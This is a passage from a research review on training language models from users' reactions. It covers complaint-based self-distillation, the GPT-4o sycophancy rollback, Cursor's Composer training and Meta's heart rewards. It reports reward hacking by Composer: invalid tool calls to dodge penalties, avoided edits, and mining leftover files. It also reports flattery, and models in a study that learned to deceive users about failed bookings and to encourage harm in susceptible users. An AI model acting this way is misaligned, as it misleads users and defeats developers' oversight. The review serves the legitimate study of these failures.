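Averaging offers this protection only if the data contain enough similar requests, and real requests vary so much that there may be none to balance out a rare detail. Leaving such details out of the teacher's context is safer. SLIFT does this by showing the teacher only the fixes. With this part of the method alone, Qwen3-8B scored 51.9 on MemoryBench and Ministral3-14B scored 51.4, compared with 49.6 and 48.7 when the teacher read the whole message. SLIFT also adds a term that keeps the model close to its old behaviour, so the choice of text may not explain the whole difference.

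### Complaints that are misunderstood or dishonest

Self-distillation can only teach a model corrections that it would already make after reading the complaint. If a model takes "be concise" as an instruction for later answers, its hindsight policy will hardly shorten the present one. Kleine Buening and colleagues expect the method to work best for models that interpret feedback reliably, but their results fit this only partly, since the smaller Qwen model gained more than the larger one on AlpacaEval 2. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) found only modest gains when agents learned in this way from the results of their actions. It proposes also training the model to predict the feedback, to help the model understand it better.

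Wang and colleagues' results show another weakness of distillation. Many replies don't explain how to improve an answer, so they contain nothing to turn into a hint, though almost any reply gives some evidence of whether the answer was good. Distillation alone took about 30 sessions to learn the simulated users' preferences, compared with 14 for training on scores alone and 10 for the combination.

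A model can also learn something false from a complaint it understands perfectly. Suppose a user insists that water is dry. If the model accepts this, the probability of the right answer, "YES", might fall from 0.5 to 0.1 under the hindsight policy. Its advantage would be −1.6, and training would make that answer less likely for the next person who asks. If the model rejects the claim, the two policies stay close and it learns almost nothing from the message. The main protection against false complaints is therefore the model's resistance to them in conversation. A model that accepts them too easily would learn to give wrong answers even before anyone objects.

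The method can't detect deliberate manipulation either. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding principles to the hindsight prompt to govern how the model interprets users' messages, but they didn't test this safeguard. In their experiments with a single simulated user, 50 messages were enough to change the model's style, and a malicious user might not need many more to manipulate the model.

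## Is feedback from real users too noisy to train on?

Even honest users may be too vague, or too particular in their tastes, for their reactions to help much in training. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that training on what users wrote in their complaints sometimes improved a model and sometimes made it much worse. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) responded that complaints are a strong signal, and that the models researchers use as judges fail to detect the improvement that comes from training on them.

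### How much of a conversation is feedback?

Liu and colleagues read 109 conversations and labelled every user message after the first. Of these conversations, 75 came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose users were mostly trying out models, and 34 came from WildChat, whose users more often had everyday tasks. Two annotators agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback (kappa = 0.70).

Liu and colleagues' annotators found feedback in nearly every follow-up message in WildChat, including 30 of the 34 second messages and 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. The LMSYS rate was lower, at 43 of 74 second messages, even though earlier researchers had picked those conversations because they contained feedback. WildFeedback also drew on WildChat but found feedback in under 4% of conversations, so Liu and colleagues must have used a much broader definition. For example, they counted "Could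 you label y-axis in this plot?" as feedback, though the user may have been either pointing out a fault or just taking the next step.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini look for feedback automatically. On the fully labelled conversations, 61% of the messages it marked were feedback, and it found 36% of the real cases. When it also had to separate praise from complaints, only 30% of the messages it called complaints were complaints. The model was right 55% of the time on this three-way question but only 42% of the time on whether a message was feedback at all. Any correct answer to the first question is also correct on the second, so the researchers must have counted the two differently. They used this detector to choose the "complaints" for their later experiments, so by either count, many of those were probably ordinary messages.

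### Praise for the wrong reasons

Liu and colleagues also examined which requests led to praise. They scored samples of 1,000 requests with Perspective, an automatic rater of toxic language. In both collections, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. When they read some of the praised exchanges, they found that users tended to praise a model for not refusing an improper request.

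Many of the praised requests in LMSYS were jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model into breaking its safety rules, and the praise encouraged the model to go further. On a 0-to-1 scale of request quality, based on criteria such as specificity, praised LMSYS requests averaged 0.18 and random ones 0.31. In WildChat, praised requests scored slightly above random ones, and many were creative. The meaning of praise therefore depends on who uses the service, and a developer who trained on praise from LMSYS would partly be rewarding the model for complying with jailbreaks.

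Praise can also be just politeness. In Kongsilp's experiments, simulated shoppers often thanked the model for trying after it had failed to buy anything. Each night, a program used these reactions to choose what the model should learn from. In three of five runs, it counted one to three polite goodbyes as successes on the first night. The model's score in those runs fell to 3 or less out of 100 the next day and never recovered. A later version of the program first checked whether each message was a clear verdict on the result. It misread 1.0% of such goodbyes and polite complaints as success, down from 15.8%, but it also missed more genuine approval.

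Jailbreaks seem to be less of a problem with complaints. Refusals made up less than 3% of the answers that Liu and colleagues sampled and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere, so training on complaints would not mainly teach a model to stop refusing.

### Rewriting answers with and without the complaint

Liu and colleagues next tested whether the content of a complaint leads to a better answer. They had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers to each request that had drawn a complaint, one from the request alone and one from the request, the old answer, and the complaint. A reward model then scored both answers, either with the complaint added to the request or without it. The table shows how often the answer written with the complaint scored higher.

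| Source of the conversations | Reward model sees the complaint | Reward model does not see it |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | 48% | 19% |
| WildChat | 44% | 9% |

The complaint did not help in either case, but the comparison did not isolate its effect. The old answers came from weaker models, and GPT-4o-mini read them only when it also read the complaint. The experiments on long conversations showed that a poor earlier answer can make the next one worse, so the old answers may have hidden a benefit from the complaint.

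The reward model's preferences also depended heavily on whether its input included the user's complaint. The researchers compared the weaker models' original answers with the ones those models gave after the complaint. Without the complaint, the reward model preferred the original answer in roughly three quarters of cases. With the complaint included, it preferred the later answer 58% of the time in LMSYS and 74% in WildChat.

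### Training on the rewritten answers

The researchers then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, each time on 20,000 of GPT-4o-mini's answers. They tested the resulting models on MT-Bench, 80 two-part questions written by people and scored out of 10, and on 500 requests from WildBench, which come from real users and are about five times as long. GPT-4 judged the answers. All the models in this table learned from requests that had drawn complaints, and each score is the average of five training runs.

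| Model and training conversations | MT-Bench, without complaint | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, without complaint | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint raised the MT-Bench score in three of four cases but lowered the WildBench score in all four. The largest drop, almost 20 points, was for Mistral on WildChat data. That model still did far better than the original Mistral, which scored −19 on WildBench, because all the versions gained from imitating GPT-4o-mini.

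Choosing requests that had drawn complaints didn't help on WildBench either. In all four cases, models trained on new answers to random requests scored highest, though with LMSYS data the difference was tiny. Training with KTO on praised and criticised answers, without rewriting them, lowered Vicuna's WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS data and to 24.3 with WildChat data.

The WildBench drop doesn't seem to come from the instructions given to the judge. Liu and colleagues used MT-Bench's instructions for both tests, but when they used WildBench's own instructions to score Vicuna trained on WildChat data, using the complaint still lowered the score from 4.8 to 0.1.

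The researchers suggest that users already state clearly what they want in WildBench requests, and that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unspoken wishes instead of following the request closely. This is plausible, since a model trained on the tenant's complaint could learn to invent earlier emails for other people. Liu and colleagues did not try to remove such personal complaints. In the SLIFT experiments, treating personal wishes as general rules eliminated most of one model's gain.

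### The case for complaints

Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared revisions made with and without the complaint. This comparison was fairer because both revisions started from the same flawed answer. They also filtered out personal complaints. A model classified 47.9% of the real complaints as relevant to anyone asking the same question, and a human annotator agreed with 86% of a sample of its classifications.

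The researchers took OpenAI o3's answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about programming and mathematics, and had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in each answer in four ways. In one example, Gemini removed the condition from a database command that should delete only inactive accounts, so the command deletes every account. Gemini also wrote a short complaint explaining the fix. Annotators checked 64 of the altered answers and confirmed that 92% were wrong.

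After Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B revised the answers, a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision addressed the complaint. It also compared the two revisions directly, without seeing the complaint.

| | Gemini, planted errors | Qwen, planted errors | Gemini, real complaints | Qwen, real complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed with the complaint | 95.6% | 77.9% | 89% | 53% |
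| Fixed without it | 86.3% | 42.7% | 70% | 26% |
| Cases where only the revision with the complaint worked | 205 | 574 | 215 | 274 |
| Judge preferred that revision in those cases | 55% | 81% | 34% | 54% |

Elsewhere the paper reports that Qwen fixed 80.8% of planted errors with the complaint and 49.2% without it, but in both sets of figures the complaint helped by more than 30 points. About a third of this benefit came from learning that the answer was wrong, since the instructions for revising without a complaint didn't mention an error. Qwen fixed 49% of errors with no feedback, 60% when told only that the answer was wrong, 66% when told what the problem was, and 81% when told how to fix it.

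The last row of the table is the main evidence against judge models.

### Why a judge might miss the better answer

The judge could recognise the planted errors when nothing else had changed, choosing o3's original answer over the damaged copy at least 96.6% of the time for every kind of error. But revisions change many things at once. The models made more changes to style, such as tone and formatting, when they revised without a complaint, and more changes to content when they were given one.

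Other evidence suggests that judges give too much weight to style. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, showed five judge models pairs of answers with the same content, one with headings and other formatting and one in plain prose. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the models chose the formatted answer between 73% and 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average.

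Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared answers that had both been revised twice. They took revisions that Gemini had made without the complaint and that had failed to fix the problem, then had Gemini produce two new versions of each, one with the complaint and one without it. The judge preferred the version made without the complaint by 57% to 29%. Even in the 123 cases where only the version made with the complaint fixed the problem, the judge chose that version just 34% of the time.

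A judge may also fail because the question is too hard for it. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) treats a judge without an answer key as having to solve the problem itself, so its verdict is only as reliable as its own solution. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges underrate models more accurate than themselves, because they cannot give credit for right answers to questions they get wrong themselves.

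The study of complaints shows a similar pattern. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it was right 88% of the time on errors that it could fix unaided and 72% of the time on errors for which it had needed the complaint. The second group may simply have been harder. When GPT-OSS-20B wrote the revisions, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly in 95% of the cases where only the complaint had led to a fix. Judges therefore seem to be biased against answers that use feedback mainly when the error is hard to spot and the wrong answer looks good.

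### Does this answer the doubts about training?

The evidence that complaints help is strong for planted errors, where dealing with the complaint meant fixing a known mistake and the checker's verdicts agreed well with a human's.

Success on real complaints is less certain, because a revision only has to address the feedback, even when the feedback is wrong. If a user insists that water is dry, a revision that agrees counts as a success. This favours revisions written with access to the complaint, whether or not they are better. The checker's verdicts also agreed only weakly with a human's here (kappa = 0.24), although kappa can be low when nearly every case gets the same verdict, so the checker may be somewhat better than this score indicates.

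Random mistakes by the checker cannot explain the result, however. Gemini's revisions passed 19 percentage points more often with the complaint than without it. In 215 of the 1,000 real cases, only the revision with the complaint passed, which implies that only the revision without it passed in about 25. Random mistakes would produce both kinds of case about equally often, so they could account for only about 25 of the 215. The checker could still systematically favour answers that reflect the complaint.

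Missing information about what the user wanted also partly explains the judge's poor choices on real complaints. Liu and colleagues' reward model scored answers written with the complaint much higher when it was given the complaint too. Missing information explains less of the judge's performance on planted errors, because the question itself usually shows which answer is right. The judge's 55% on Gemini's revisions is therefore better evidence of bias than the more striking 34%.

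A larger gap in the argument is that Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained no model. They expect their findings to hold in training, but a model may fix one answer without learning anything that improves the next. The planted errors were not mistakes o3 had made, so correcting them gives little evidence of whether complaints can change how a model usually behaves.

Bias in the judge does not easily explain the split result from training either. GPT-4 judged both tests, and models trained with the complaints mostly gained on one and always lost on the other. A general bias against these models would have lowered their scores on both. GPT-4 may have been less reliable on the longer WildBench requests, but nobody has tested this. Kleine Buening and colleagues obtained small gains with self-distillation on IFEval, where a program checks the answers, which suggests that real follow-ups can help even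 when no judge's bias could inflate the scores.

The two studies are compatible. Liu and colleagues showed that one way of training fails on demanding requests when many of the supposed complaints are personal or aren't complaints. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed that a relevant complaint often improves the answer it concerns, and that a judge can miss the improvement. Neither study establishes whether training on carefully selected, relevant complaints improves a model's answers to new requests.

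### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would train models on complaints and measure the results without relying on a judge's taste. It should begin with complaints about the answers of the very model it will train, so that they concern that model's own faults. The model would revise each of those answers five times, always starting from the same flawed text:

| What the model reads before revising | What this version is for |
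|---|---|
| No feedback | Shows what a second attempt achieves |
| "Something is wrong with this answer" | Shows whether knowing there is an error is enough |
| A complaint from an unrelated conversation | Shows whether any complaint has the same effect |
| The user's own complaint | Tests the content of the feedback |
| A verified correct answer | Shows how much this kind of training can achieve |

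The researchers would train a fresh copy of the model on each set of revisions, using the same number of examples and the same method, and repeat the training several times. They should first remove differences in formatting, so that no copy scores higher because it learned a more attractive layout. They should run the whole comparison twice, once with all the complaints and once with only those that apply to anyone making the request. Kongsilp included a version like the one in the last row, trained only on attempts that had really succeeded. Without such a version, a failure could be due to either poor complaints or a poor training method.

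The test would use new requests from other people, with results that a program can check, such as code with hidden tests. Separately, a judge model would score the same answers with and without the correct solution. Having the solution can greatly change a judge's scores. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) reports that a judge with the answer key estimated accuracy at 20.1%, when the true figure was 20.4%. Without the key, Qwen3-14B estimated it at 48.4%. For requests with no checkable answer, such as the email to the landlord, people who had needed similar emails could choose between answers without knowing which model wrote them.

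If the copy trained with users' own complaints did better on the checked tasks than the copies trained with no feedback, with the bare warning and with the unrelated complaints, it must have learned something general from the content of the complaints. If the judge without the solutions still preferred another copy, Don-Yehiya and colleagues would be right that such judges hide the benefit. If users' complaints helped only after the personal ones were removed, Liu and colleagues would have been right about the raw data but too pessimistic about what a developer could do with it. If the complaints didn't help even then but the verified answers did, the problem would be the complaints themselves.

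The test would have to be large, because the gains so far are small. Suppose that two of the trained copies are compared, that only one of them is right on 20% of questions, and that one scores 2 percentage points higher overall. The researchers would need about 3,900 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With the 541 requests in IFEval, the difference would have to be about 5 points for them to have the same chance of detecting it.

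## What goes wrong when a deployed model is trained on its users' reactions?

A company with a popular product can detect small improvements in a model more easily than most researchers. In an A/B test, it gives two versions of the model to randomly chosen groups of users and compares how the groups react. It can also use those reactions as a reward in training, without paying anyone to write or rate answers. The model then learns to do whatever gets a good reaction, which isn't always good work.

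### Retraining a coding model every five hours

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, which can run on the company's own model, Composer. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explained in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Cursor can release a retrained Composer as often as every five hours. Each cycle has five steps:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version, over billions of tokens of interaction.
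2. Software turns these responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights.
4. Cursor tests the new version, partly on CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
5. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version and starts collecting reactions to it.

Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments. Cursor can simulate a programmer's computer well, but the programmer is much harder to simulate, so it trains its models on the reactions of real programmers.

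A short cycle between collecting reactions and retraining keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so. This matters because training on reactions to an older version of the model can push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Each update also needs a large batch of reactions, because a single reaction carries little information. Suppose 10% of requests lead to a dissatisfied follow-up message, and a better version of the model lowers this to 9.7%. Cursor would need about 155,000 requests to each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

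In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, real-time training increased the persistence of the model's edits in users' code by 2.28%, and reduced dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13% and response time by 10.3%. These gains are small, and Cursor did not publish the underlying rates. But they were measured on people doing their own work, without a judge model deciding which version was better.

### How Composer exploited its reward

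Composer calls tools for actions such as reading a file or running a command. At first, Cursor discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call, and Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of succeeding at a task, and receives a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. An honest attempt receives 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. A broken tool call receives 0, because training discards the example. Training therefore makes honest attempts at such tasks less likely and never penalises the broken calls. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples.

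The second problem was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so the model could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of making a risky edit. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but its formula never made asking too many questions a disadvantage. The model made fewer and fewer edits until Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the editing rate.

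A developer who looks only at how well users receive the edits could easily miss this problem. If a model attempts only safe edits, users will probably keep a larger share of them, even though the model is doing less of the work.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to detect. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. But a real programmer who wanted an edit and got a needless question is likely to complain, which helps the company find the fault. This works when users can recognise the fault and dislike it.

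Cursor has kept finding new problems of this kind. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained mainly in simulated coding sessions, with extra rewards for coding style and communication. During training, the model started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using only the command line instead of its other tools. The company added more rewards when it saw such habits.

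The next version had to rebuild features removed from existing programs, but it sometimes recovered the missing information from leftover files instead. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026, AI monitoring tools helped the company find these workarounds. The rewards came from automatic tests, so replacing users' reactions with programmed checks doesn't remove the problem.

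Composer 2.5's training also corrected bad tool calls more precisely. When the model called a tool that didn't exist, the software inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point and applied self-distillation to that step alone. This avoids penalising hundreds of valid steps for one mistake.

SpaceXAI has since acquired Cursor, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes a model the two companies trained together using trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including users' interactions with code and tools. The announcement does not mention updates every few hours, so this larger model may have learned from users only through stored records.

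### The GPT-4o update

A ChatGPT user may be less able than a programmer to spot a fault in an answer, and may even like the answer better because of it. The best-documented case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, it explained that the update had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

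OpenAI still considered these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. The memory feature also made it worse in some cases. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

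Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI examined it separately. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the reward for an answer is

v × quality + w × thumbs-up rate

where v and w are weights that the developer chooses. An accurate answer has a quality of 1.0 and gets a thumbs-up from 6% of users. A flattering answer has a quality of 0.9 and gets one from 8%. If v is 1, the accurate answer scores 1.0 + 0.06w and the flattering one 0.9 + 0.08w, so the flattering answer wins once w exceeds 5. For other values of v, it wins once w exceeds 5v.

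| Weights | Accurate answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before: v = 1, w = 3 | 1.18 | 1.14 |
| More weight on ratings: v = 1, w = 4 | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| Less weight on quality: v = 0.7, w = 3 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Both changes: v = 0.7, w = 4 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Either change alone leaves the accurate answer ahead, but together they put the flattering one ahead. The KL penalty used in RLHF would make the effect on the model gradual. With β at 0.1, the original weights would multiply the odds of flattery by e^(−0.4), or 0.67, relative to the reference model, and the new weights would multiply them by e^0.1, or 1.11. Users would see more flattery but still get plenty of accurate answers.

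### Why the tests missed it

The new model generally did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions, and the users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time.

The A/B tests could hardly have caught the problem, because they relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings as the new reward. A test can reveal a faulty reward only if it measures something the reward leaves out. In the invented example, the flattering answer wins a test that compares thumbs-up rates, whatever the weights are.

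Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. A New York Times investigation, summarised by The Decoder, reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the new version, known internally as "HH", too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. HH had won the A/B tests because its users came back more often, and management put those results ahead of the warning.

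Choosing releases by A/B test can shift a product towards what users reward, even if the company doesn't train on their ratings. A company that tries many versions and keeps the ones people return to will gradually favour whatever brings them back. Removing the thumbs-up reward from training therefore doesn't fully solve the problem if the same kind of reaction decides which model the company releases.

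After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised several changes to its procedure:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to those it runs before a release.
- Problems with honesty, reliability or personality could block a launch, even if the A/B results looked good.
- Expert testers' impressions would carry more weight.
- Some versions would first go to volunteers who wanted to give feedback.
- The company would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

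Some evidence suggests that working on sycophancy directly helps. VentureBeat reported that with GPT-5, OpenAI deliberately cut sycophantic responses from 14.5% to under 6%. But many users found the new model's cooler tone jarring. In February 2026, Fortune described a small group of users protesting against the removal of GPT-4o, some of whom were deeply attached to it. OpenAI said that it had considered users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and had let users choose a tone such as "friendly".

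Letting users choose a model's tone is sensible because tastes differ. Users who like warmth can have it without the developer training the model to be warm with everyone. This doesn't solve sycophancy, though, because a model can agree with a false claim in any tone.

OpenAI has not given up training on users' reactions. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* (2025) reported that the company's chief executive had asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". The approach had greatly increased daily use, and he thought OpenAI had dealt with its worst effects.

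According to the Journal, OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices showed little improvement in OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning, so people can evidently like a model much better without its becoming much more capable. Some staff had warned that overusing this feedback could make the model unsafe.

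### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), published by Meta, describes a more controlled experiment on real users. The researchers trained a chatbot partly on "love" reactions, the hearts that Meta AI users can attach to answers. Only about one answer in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million answers, 10% of them with hearts, to predict whether a new answer would get one.

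They used this prediction as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, which both came from experts' judgements. They made three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, changing only the weight on hearts and keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
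|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers | About 1,000 | About 1,097 | About 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | not applicable | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The trained models became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The models also kept saying goodbye. In the training data, answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often use hearts to close a pleasant conversation. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said "bye" turn after turn to a user who was still writing. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

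The gain in hearts looks smaller in absolute terms. A weight of 0.3 added about 280 hearts per million answers and lowered the average helpfulness score by 16%. For a weight of 0.1, Han and colleagues estimated between 7 and 187 extra hearts per million, but they treated every prompt as independent. One person can send many prompts and give many hearts, so the true range is probably wider.

The main defence was to use separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and it only partly worked. The reward for hearts tended to penalise justified refusals, because users rarely give a heart to an answer that refuses their request. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to offset this penalty. Safety scores still fell slightly in both trained versions.

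The goodbyes may have arisen partly because each reward was used to score answers to its own set of prompts, so no other reward could penalise a needless goodbye on the hearts prompts. The researchers suggest, but did not test, counting hearts only for answers that already score highly on helpfulness. In the invented example above, a minimum quality of 0.95 would exclude the flattering answer however much weight the ratings had. This approach would fail if the helpfulness score also overrated flattery.

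The hearts model predicted users' reactions well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts after release, so a developer could use it to block a version that users would like less. But a developer who relied on it alone would have chosen the version that said "bye" most often, and the model was poor at telling true answers from false ones. The researchers therefore recommend combining it with checks on facts, safety and instruction following.

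### Models that learn whom to manipulate

Meta's averages can hide what happens to a small group of users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, because testing some of the situations on real users would have been unethical. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training. After each round of conversations, they trained it with KTO on the answers that the simulated users had rated especially well or badly.

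| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish | Encourage it and leave out the dangers |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about an error | Say that the booking had succeeded, or discourage the trip |
| Asking whether to try something harmful | A good experience soon after trying it | Play down the risks |
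| Asking about politics | Agreement | Agree even with extreme views |

The model learned these behaviours within a few rounds. At first all the users rewarded them, which is unrealistic, so the researchers repeated the conversations about personal problems with a mixture of users, most of whom rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from details about their character. It encouraged them and gave everyone else appropriate answers.

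Training can reward harmful encouragement even if only a small group of users responds well to it. Suppose that good advice gets a thumbs-up from 6% of users, while harmful encouragement gets one from 60% of a susceptible 2% and from 3% of the rest. A model that encourages everybody gets a thumbs-up from 4.1% of users, so training would discourage this. But a model that encourages only the susceptible users and gives everyone else good advice gets 7.1%, more than the 6% it would get by advising everybody well.

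A model is less able to tailor its answers to individual paid raters because it usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer. It can still exploit weaknesses that raters have in common. When users give the ratings, the model can learn a lot about each of them from their messages and any saved memories.

The researchers tried two defences. They first mixed in examples from standard safety datasets, which made little difference even when these made up as much as 75% of the training data. They then had GPT-4o mini remove conversations in which the model had behaved harmfully. This often reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it, partly because the model could learn harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that the filter let through.

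In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it also led the model to talk people out of travelling. For example, the model asked whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The filter judges one conversation at a time, and in a single conversation such a question looks harmless.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Adding safety data improved the test scores in some cases without making the model much safer. Williams and colleagues recommend that developers inspect flagged answers to the kinds of users and requests found in training. A general test may never include the details that trigger the behaviour.

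The study's main limitation is that language models played the users. A model told to reward harmful encouragement will do so far more consistently than a real person. The study also used small models that are now old, although the same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion weights. The study shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does in real products.

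### What real ratings reward

Sharma and colleagues' study of ratings of Claude suggests that real users, too, can favour conversations that mislead them. Severe cases were rare in a wider sample of 1.5 million conversations. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand.

The same researchers tested whether an ordinary reward model shares this preference. They wrote 360 requests that invited a harmful kind of help, such as making a personal moral decision for the user, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each. They then picked the answer that the reward model scored highest from a growing number of candidates, which imitates training increasingly hard against that model.

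The share of harmful answers barely changed. Users seemed to give harmful answers more thumbs-ups. The reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, did not clearly score the harmful ones higher, but it did not penalise them either. Combining several rewards is therefore a weak defence if none of them penalises the fault that users like.

The mix of ratings can also change as a model improves. Between late 2024 and late 2025, a growing share of the conversations that users rated were potentially distorting. The researchers couldn't identify the cause, but one possibility is that better models make fewer obvious mistakes, so fewer users complain. Ratings would then reflect plain errors less and users' enjoyment more, so a weight on thumbs-ups that was safe for one version might be too high for the next.

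### Waiting for better evidence

One defence is to collect feedback only after the user knows how things turned out. In the shopping experiment by Liang, Hu and colleagues, this left far fewer customers with regrets. OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o update to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, and Sharma and colleagues recommend training on long-term outcomes.

Companies can easily measure whether users come back, but that can be the wrong outcome for judging training on users' reactions. The disputed GPT-4o update did well on this measure. At Meta, users who gave hearts to 10 percentage points more of their first day's answers had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. Return visits would therefore probably have made the training on hearts look successful instead of exposing its faults.

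It is better to measure an outcome that a pleasant answer cannot change, such as whether a booking exists or whether code still works a month later. Checking bookings would show that a model had lied about them, but it still wouldn't show that the model had talked someone out of a trip they wanted to take.

Waiting also conflicts with rapid retraining. If Cursor released a new version every five hours and judged each edit after two weeks, it would be judging a model 67 versions old. At present, Composer usually gets feedback within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as the model takes on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. A developer could train on quick reactions and use slower outcomes only to decide whether to keep the new version.

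### Limiting one person's influence

Some people may rate answers dishonestly to teach a model harmful behaviour. A developer can reduce this risk by limiting how much any one user's ratings count. Suppose 999 people each send 20 ratings a week and one person sends 2,000. That person supplies about 9% of all ratings, but only 0.1% if the developer counts at most 20 from each user.

The evidence for such limits is indirect. Jin, Xu and colleagues got better results when the same amount of data came from many users instead of a few, but they weren't studying dishonest users. A limit also doesn't protect against the pattern Williams and colleagues found, because the susceptible 2% were many separate people, each rating their own conversations.

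Each user has more influence on a model when it learns from a smaller group. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, whose code may differ from everyone else's. Such a version could fit its users better, but a few careless or dishonest people would affect it far more than they would a model trained on all users' reactions.

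## Which conversations can be used for training, and whom do they represent?

A user can influence later versions of a model only if the developer may train on that user's conversations. Suppose the tenant with the broken heating tells ChatGPT, "Mention that this is my fourth email." The tenant's settings have to allow OpenAI to train on this message. The company then has to store the conversation, remove personal details and select it from an enormous number of others. Finally, a person or a model has to determine what the later model should learn from it.

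### What the settings allow

According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. Since October 2025, people with consumer Claude accounts have had to choose whether to allow training on their conversations in order to keep using Claude, as Anthropic announced that year. But Tech2Geek reported that the switch in the pop-up was already on, so anyone who clicked through without reading would have agreed.

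| | ChatGPT, personal accounts | Claude, personal accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Can the company train on ordinary chats? | Yes, unless the user turns the setting off | Yes, if the user allows it |
| Which chats does a change of setting affect? | Turning it off protects new chats only | Turning it on covers new and resumed chats |
| What about private modes? | No training on temporary chats, which OpenAI may keep for 30 days | No training on incognito chats |
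| What happens after a thumbs-up or thumbs-down? | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out | Anthropic keeps the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it |
| What happens to a deleted chat? | OpenAI removes it within 30 days, with exceptions | Anthropic removes it within 30 days and doesn't use it in future training |

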